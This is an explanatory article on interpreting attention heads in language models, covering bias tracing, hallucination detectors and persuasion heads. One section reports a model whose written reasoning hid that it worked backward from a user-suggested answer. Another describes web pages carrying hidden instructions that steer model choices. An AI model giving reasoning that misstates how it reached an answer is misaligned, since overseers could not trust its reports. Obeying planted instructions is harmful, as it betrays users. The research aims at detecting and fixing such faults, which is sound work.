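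In Kamath and colleagues' clearest example, the model answers a yes-or-no question, "The color of a banana is yellow?" It answers "Yes", but if "red" replaces "yellow", it answers "No". In both cases, the graph traced the answer back to similar features at "banana", so those features did not explain why the answers differed. However, the information was carried by different heads, which Kamath and colleagues call concordance heads in the yellow prompt and discordance heads in the red one.

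This happens because, in the concordance heads, the feature pair yellow and banana raises the attention score, while red and banana lowers it. The discordance heads do the reverse. The table gives invented scores for one concordance head attending from the colour word to "banana".

| Pair of features | "yellow" | "red" |
|---|---|---|
| The colour and banana | +3 | −2 |
| The colour and nouns in general | +0.5 | +0.5 |
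| All other terms | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Attention score | 4 | −1 |

If the only other position has a score of 1, softmax gives "banana" a weight of 0.95 in the yellow prompt and 0.12 in the red one. When the concordance heads attend to "banana", they pass on a feature for plausible properties, which leads the model to answer "Yes". The discordance heads pass on a feature for statements that don't fit together, which leads it to answer "No".

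Kamath and colleagues tested this on the yellow prompt by suppressing a yellow feature and adding a red one only in the queries of these heads. The concordance heads then attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer changed to "No". Scaling the output of even one such head could change the answer.

The same heads respond to sums. The model answers "Yes" to "18+5=23?" and "No" when 6 replaces 5. The heads match the second number with a feature for numbers that are five apart. The researchers found no clear evidence in either example that the model first worked out the right answer and then compared it with the one in the question. If the model explained its "Yes" by writing that 18 plus 5 makes 23, the arithmetic would be correct, but the explanation might not describe how the model reached its answer.

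### What the feature pairs leave unexplained

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs, which hold attention fixed, gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They add that even in these cases the graphs cover only a small part of what the model does. Kamath and colleagues present selected examples of the newer method but give no comparable figure, so it's unclear how much the share has risen.

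The method has several reported limits. It explains an attention score, but the attention weight also depends on the scores of competing positions. A head may attend to "banana" because something lowered the score of another word, and a researcher still has to look for such cases by hand. In many models, the head also adjusts queries and keys according to their positions, which adds information that is not in the residual stream.

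Missing features can also end the trace early. In a multiple-choice question about the end of World War II, the heads attended to the option with "correct answer" features. Kamath and colleagues could not fully explain what had activated those features, because much of the input to them came from parts of the vectors not captured by the features they had identified.

Compensating heads were again a problem for interventions in the "Aunt Sally" example. To stop the model from predicting "Sally", the researchers had to alter roughly 3–10% of its heads. When they froze the attention of the other heads, they had to alter fewer than half as many, presumably because later heads could no longer compensate.

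Other researchers are developing different ways to split the scores. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, divide the space that queries and keys share into a few interpretable parts. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) also accounts for the head's output. It describes a head with a set of rules. Each rule applies when one feature appears somewhere before another, and makes an output feature more or less likely.

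### Does the written reasoning match the computation?

Lindsey and colleagues found a case in which a model's written steps did not match how it reached its answer. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a calculation that involved finding cos(23423) and multiplying it by 5, and told it that someone had worked out the answer by hand as 4. The model wrote its steps in the usual order and gave the cosine as 0.8. The attribution graph indicated that it got 0.8 by dividing the suggested answer by 5. Suppressing the features for 4, 5 or division by 5 moved the response away from 0.8.

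The researchers then varied the suggested answer, and the model's written steps consistently ended at the suggested number. In an easier problem that required the square root of 64, the model always calculated 8 and reached the right answer despite the suggestion. The prompts were artificial, and the researchers already suspected what they would find. Because their graphs held attention fixed, they also could not explain why the model attended to the suggested answer. Examining feature pairs might explain this, but the examples Kamath and colleagues describe do not include this prompt.

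An attention map could have given a warning in this case. If heads attend from "0.8" to the suggested "4" while the written steps never mention the suggestion, the model may be using information that those steps leave out. But the model might instead be attending to the suggestion to check it.

Blocking attention to the suggestion would be a stronger test. If the cosine changed, the model had relied on the suggestion but left it out of its explanation. Similarly, if blocking attention to a written step changes nothing that follows, the answer probably did not depend on that step, unless the same information was available elsewhere. Bogdan and colleagues cite earlier studies in which researchers deleted or rewrote many sentences in a chain of thought with little effect on accuracy.

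Attention evidence is more useful for exposing a mismatch between a model's written reasoning and its computation than for ruling one out. If blocking attention to a sentence changes the answer, the model used information at those positions, but the words may not express that information. Blocking every head at once also puts the model in a state that never occurs in normal use.

The mismatch matters for social bias because written reasoning can look neutral when the answer is biased. Pearman and colleagues found explicitly biased statements in the reasoning on only one of their four benchmarks. A developer can start with the kind of test that Lindsey and colleagues used on the suggested answer, changing "she" to "he" in the prompt and letting the model reason again from the start. If this changes the answer over many runs but gender never appears in the written reasoning, something that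 influenced the answer is missing from the reasoning.

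## How can a developer use these methods to find a fault?

A developer who suspects a bias should first measure it in the model's output, then use attention maps only to choose which parts of the model to test. *Week 7*, a set of course notes from the Bau Lab, teaches a similar order: find the input words that matter, see which heads attend to them, patch those heads and validate the result. According to the notes, raw attention is reliable for spotting errors such as a model attending to padding (filler tokens that make inputs equally long), but not for measuring which words determined an output.

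This example and its numbers are invented. A bank's AI assistant reads application forms and recommends a credit limit of £2,000 or £5,000. It runs on an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download. The model has 32 layers with 32 attention heads each. An employee notices that the recommended limit drops when the name on a form changes from Daniel to Emily.

### Measuring the gap

The developer writes 400 pairs of forms. The forms in each pair differ only in the applicant's first name, which is typical of men in one and of women in the other. Both names have the same number of tokens, which makes later patching easier. The model always gives its most probable answer, so random sampling adds no noise.

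In 60 pairs, only the man's form gets the higher limit. In 12 pairs, only the woman's does, and in the other 328 the answers match. The gap is (60 − 12)/400, or 12 percentage points, which averages £360 per applicant. If gender made no difference, the 72 mismatched pairs should split about evenly.

As a control, the developer replaces each man's name with another man's name. The answer changes in 28 pairs, 15 in one direction and 13 in the other. If the original pairs had split this evenly, the developer should have stopped there or waited for more data, because there would have been no gender gap to trace.

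For the internal tests, the developer labels the two limits A and B, varies which limit gets which label, and subtracts the lower limit's logit from the higher limit's. The difference is 0.80 smaller on average with a woman's name.

### From maps to candidate heads

The developer uses 200 of the pairs to choose heads and keeps the other 200 for testing. On the first 200, 40 of the 1,024 heads put at least 10% of the final token's attention on the name. The name doesn't come first in the prompt, so it is unlikely to be an attention sink.

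If no head had stood out, the developer should stop using maps and patch whole layers instead. The name could still matter, because an early head could copy information about it to the income line, and a later head could collect that information from there without attending to the name.

Next, the developer calculates each head's contribution, the attention weight times the length of the transformed value vector.

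| Head (layer-head) | Weight on the name | Vector length | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-3 | 0.62 | 0.1 | 0.06 |
| 19-7 | 0.18 | 2.5 | 0.45 |

Head 14-3 has the more striking attention map, but head 19-7 contributes about seven times as much. Twelve of the 40 heads have a contribution of at least 0.2. If none had reached 0.2, the developer should drop all 40 heads and look at the MLP layers and the residual stream. A large contribution isn't evidence of bias, because a head might copy the name only so that the assistant can address the applicant.

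### Patching against random heads

The developer patches the 12 heads one at a time on the first half of the pairs and selects the five with the largest effects. On the second half, the developer runs the model on each woman's form and replaces the outputs of all five heads with their outputs from the matching man's form.

| Patch | Part of the 0.80 gap closed |
|---|---|
| Five chosen heads, man's name | 0.44 |
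| 100 random sets of five heads from the same layers, average | 0.02 |
| The random set with the largest effect | 0.11 |
| Five chosen heads, another woman's name | 0.03 |

The chosen heads close 55% of the gap, far more than any random set. The last row shows that changing the name alone doesn't produce the effect. If 0.44 had fallen within the range of the random sets, or if another woman's name had worked just as well, the developer should have rejected these heads as an explanation.

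### New prompts and a fix

The same five heads then face prompts that played no part in choosing them.

| Prompts | Gap in the lead | Share closed by the five heads |
|---|---|---|
| New names on the same form | 0.76 | 50% |
| Reworded form | 0.70 | 47% |
| Application written as a letter | 0.65 | 9% |

The heads account for much of the bias in forms but little of it in letters, although letters show a similar gap. The developer can therefore make a claim only about forms. If the heads' share of the bias had dropped to the level of random heads on every new set of prompts, the finding would apply only to the original prompts and would not be worth building a fix on.

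The developer could replace each head's output with its average over many applications, or withhold the name from the assistant. The developer tests each fix on new applications, measures accuracy on cases where the bank's rules give a definite answer, and runs a general knowledge test.

| Version | Gap, forms (points) | Gap, letters (points) | Bank's cases | General test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 12 | 10 | 84% | 68% |
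| Five chosen heads averaged | 5 | 9 | 83% | 67% |
| Five random heads averaged | 12 | 10 | 83% | 67% |
| Name withheld | 1 | 2 | 84% | 68% |

Given these results, the developer should withhold the name, which works better and requires no change to the model. The forms may still contain other clues to gender. Karvonen and Marks found bias in hiring decisions even when CVs gave no names, so a further test should vary details such as membership of a women's sports club.

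The developer should reject any fix that closes the gap by damaging the model or by giving almost everyone £2,000. If the gap closes on new prompts while accuracy and the average limit stay steady, the developer can end the inquiry and use the matched pairs as a routine test for later versions.

### Detecting unsupported statements

Attention weights have already helped researchers detect a different fault. A model that summarises a document sometimes adds details that the document doesn't support. Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, tested whether attention to the source text could reveal this. For each head and each new token, they calculated

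lookback ratio = average weight per source token / (average weight per source token + average weight per generated token)

Suppose a head puts 0.6 of its attention on a 100-token source and 0.4 on the 20 tokens written so far. The averages per token are 0.006 and 0.02, so the ratio is 0.006/0.026, or 0.23, even though the source gets most of the attention.

Llama-2-7B-Chat has 1,024 heads, so it produces 1,024 ratios per token. Chuang and colleagues averaged each head's ratios over a passage and trained a simple classifier on the averages to predict whether the source supported the passage. GPT-4o labelled the training passages, and its labels agreed with human judgements 97% of the time on a sample of 70 summaries.

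The table gives each detector's AUROC score, which is the percentage chance that it ranks a randomly chosen supported passage above a randomly chosen unsupported one. Guessing would score 50. The first two detectors were trained on summaries and tested on questions, or the reverse. The third is a separate model that checks whether one text follows from another.

| Detector | Summaries, marked passages | Questions, marked passages | Summaries, 8-token windows | Questions, 8-token windows |
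|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookback ratios | 85.3 | 82.0 | 66.1 | 66.0 |
| Internal vectors, layer 28 | 83.6 | 84.7 | 57.7 | 58.8 |
| Text comparison | 76.6 | 58.6 | 57.1 | 61.8 |

Each marked passage is either wholly supported or wholly unsupported. In practice, nobody marks passages in advance, so the 8-token windows are a more realistic test. Lookback ratios did best on these windows when applied to a new task, but a score of 66 still means many errors. The internal vectors did better on windows when training and testing both used questions (97.3 against 87.1), so the advantage of lookback ratios was in carrying over to a new task.

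The signal was also spread across many heads. A detector that used only the ten most heavily weighted heads scored 71.2 on summaries, compared with 85.3 for all 1,024. More attention to the source predicted a supported statement for some heads and an unsupported one for others. Someone looking at a single map could easily draw the wrong conclusion.

Chuang and colleagues then used the detector to guide the model's writing. The model drafted eight versions of each 8-token chunk and kept the one the detector scored best. On 1,000 news articles, the share of correct summaries rose from 49.0% to 58.6%. A text-comparison model trained on about 731,000 examples did about as well when used the same way (59.0%). The method needs 1,000 to 2,000 labelled examples, takes longer because of the extra drafts, and can't help if all eight drafts are wrong.

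### Does the detector work on another model?

A detector trained on one model depends on what each head does in that model, and the head with the same number in another model may do something else. Chuang and colleagues therefore fitted a regression to map the 1,600 heads of Llama-2-13B-Chat to the 1,024 of the 7B version. On marked passages, the 7B detector then scored 73.5 for summaries and 78.2 for questions, while a detector trained on the 13B model scored 84.0 and 84.3.

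Detectors transfer much less well between models that aren't closely related. In *LEMON*, Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on five models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families and tested them on a sixth. Detectors using lookback ratios scored 51.5 on average, barely better than guessing, and 57.1 after an attempt to match attention heads across models. Using the probability the model gave to each token it wrote worked better, scoring 59.8. In one example, the lookback ratio for layer 30, head 13 was near its maximum in Llama-2-7B and close to zero in Mistral-7B.

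Their own detector, LEMON, gives the same result regardless of the order of the heads in a layer. It averaged 69.4 on the unseen models, or 65.6 without token probabilities, so attention contains some signal that different models share. An AI model labelled the data for the models that the benchmark didn't cover, which could affect all of these scores.

*AggTruth* (2025) reports that the original method performed substantially worse on summaries, and leaves it out of tests on other models because its code is hard to adapt beyond Llama-2. More recent detectors can do well when they have labelled examples. The best probe in *SIRIN* (2026), a toolkit for this problem, scored 88.0 on question answering.

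All these detectors flag statements for checking, but they don't establish why the model wrote them. A low lookback ratio, for example, could accompany an error without causing it.

### Tracing persuasion to a few heads

Patching can go further and find a cause. In *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026) studied models that answer a multiple-choice question correctly but switch to a wrong option after reading an argument for it. Across four models, such arguments turned 34% to 63% of initially correct answers into wrong ones.

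They patched one head at a time, copying its output from a neutral prompt into the persuasive one. In Llama-3-8B, patching head 24 in layer 17 raised the probability of the correct answer by 47.28 percentage points on average. The next best head raised it by 12.00 points. These averages cover only the 277 of 1,179 candidate prompts for Llama on which the persuasion had clearly worked.

Replacing only this head's attention weights added 42.10 points, so most of the fault lay in where the head attended. It copies whichever option it attends to, and the persuasive text redirects it to the wrong one. Sun and colleagues later used attention maps to find that heads in earlier layers attended to keywords in the argument. Those heads change the vectors at the answer options, which changes where the later head attends.

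A single head was also dominant in each of Gemma-3-12B and OLMo-2-7B, and two heads were dominant in Qwen3-4B. The mechanism therefore recurred in four model families, but each model needed its own search. To fix the fault, Sun and colleagues trained a small correction to the keys that these heads use, again separately for each model.

| Model | Correct under persuasion, before | After the fix | Same fix on random heads | Neutral answers unchanged by the fix |
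|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 53.7% | 75.1% | 54.2% | 95.2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 67.6% | 79.9% | 67.6% | 95.7% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 48.8% | 90.1% | 49.6% | 96.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 52.4% | 75.1% | 52.7% | 95.2% |

The random heads came from the same layers and had almost no effect, which is good evidence that the choice of head mattered. The fix also improved accuracy by 8.5 to 45.2 points on a type of argument left out of its training, such as appeals to emotion. But the test sets were small, and the 95% confidence interval for Llama's accuracy after the fix runs from 65% to 85%.

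The side effects were larger on a second task, in which models chose the best of four web pages and one page contained a hidden instruction to select it. A fix trained for this task cut how often models selected that page by 29 to 47 points, but it also changed 18% to 32% of their choices when no page contained an instruction. In OLMo, training the fix on random heads cut selection of the page by 7 points, so part of the improvement there may not depend on the chosen heads.

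Labelling these "persuasion heads" and deleting them would be a mistake, because one of them, Llama's head 24, evidently also helps the model respond to good evidence. When Sun and colleagues tested the heads on BBQ, copying that head's output from the longer version of an item into the shorter one produced the supported answer in 44.6% of 500 pairs.

*A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), which has overlapping authors, found the same head number, head 24 in layer 17, in the closely related Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers altered the model's internal values at one of ten positions and asked the model to name the position. The head helped select the answer, so its role may be to choose among options generally. Both studies used fixed sets of answers, and Sun and colleagues leave open whether the same heads matter when a model writes freely.

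### Current tools

Meta's LM Transparency Tool (Tufanov, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2024) covers the early steps of the procedure. The user selects a predicted token and sees a graph of the connections that contributed most to it. Clicking a connection shows the responsible head, with its attention map next to a map of contributions. The tool also shows which words a head or neuron makes more or less likely.

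One use that Tufanov and colleagues list is finding components that amplify bias, but their demonstrations concern other behaviour, such as how a model predicts that a war ended after it began. They tested models of up to 30 billion parameters and claim that the underlying method is about 100 times faster than patching. The method is faster because it calculates contributions from a single run without changing anything, so a developer still has to patch the components it highlights.

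*Attention Atlas* is a web tool that displays attention maps and can compare two models or two texts. It also scores how much one sentence attends to another, averaged over all layers and heads. The tool describes a high score as a strong dependency, but the average can hide what individual heads do. Its notebook is useful because it prompts the user to record a hypothesis, what the evidence leaves unresolved and what to test next.

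On the tool's bias page, a separate classifier, GUS-Net, labels words in the input text as unfair, generalising or stereotyped. These labels describe the text, not the model whose attention the tool displays. GUS-Net could label "Nurses are always women" as a stereotype even if that model gave "he" and "she" equal probability after "The nurse said that". On the bank's forms, it might label nothing, because a first name isn't a biased word, yet the assistant would still recommend lower limits for women. To measure that gap, a developer has to compare the assistant's outputs on matched prompts.

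### Access and cost

Attention maps, like other internal values, are usually unavailable for models offered only through an online service. A developer can instead have an open model read the closed model's text. *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers* (2026) tested seven open models this way on text from six models, including GPT-4, and the best AUROC for each open model was between 81.4 and 83.7. *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026) also had to use stand-in models to test Lookback Lens, which requires the maps of the model that wrote the text. A stand-in can flag an unsupported statement, but its maps describe its own processing, so they cannot locate the fault in the model that wrote the statement.

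Long inputs are a problem even with full access. At 100,000 tokens, one head's attention map has 100,000 × 100,000 entries, or 10 billion. In a text generator, almost half of these are zeros, but storing the full table at two bytes per entry still takes 20 gigabytes. The maps for all 1,024 heads in the bank's model would take about 20 terabytes.

Fast attention code processes the attention table in small blocks and never stores the whole of it, so a developer who wants to see the weights has to switch to slower code or recompute the rows of interest. For a 100,000-token prompt, the final token's row has only 100,000 entries per head, which is manageable and often enough for a test.

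Reading attention rows during generation can add little running time when the text is short. Bar-Shalom and colleagues found that their monitor added 6% to 8% to the running time of Llama-2-13B, mostly for extracting the attention weights and updating the monitor's records. They timed it on a single example, and the computation per token grows with the length of the text.

Patching takes more computation. For their BBQ test, Sun and colleagues patched every head in four models on 500 pairs each, a total of 1,984,000 interventions. In the bank's case, patching all 1,024 heads on 200 pairs would take 204,800 runs, while patching the 12 candidates takes 2,400. The random sets used as a control add another 20,000 runs. Using maps to narrow the search avoids most of the runs, but it can miss a head that never attends to the name.

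### When behavioural tests are enough

A developer can make many decisions without evidence from inside the model. Matched prompts can show whether a model is fair enough to release, which of two models has the smaller gap, and whether an update has widened the gap. They work on closed models and measure the outcome that affects applicants. If a gap appears reliably in the output, an attention map is not a reason to dismiss it.

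They can also be enough for a repair if the developer can remove the cause from the input, as with the applicant's name. Internal tests are more useful when the model needs the sensitive information for its task, or when a prompt change works in one setting and fails in another. For example, a medical assistant may need to know a patient's sex, so withholding it could make the advice worse. The developer would then have reason to find out which components use that information and whether a narrower change is possible.
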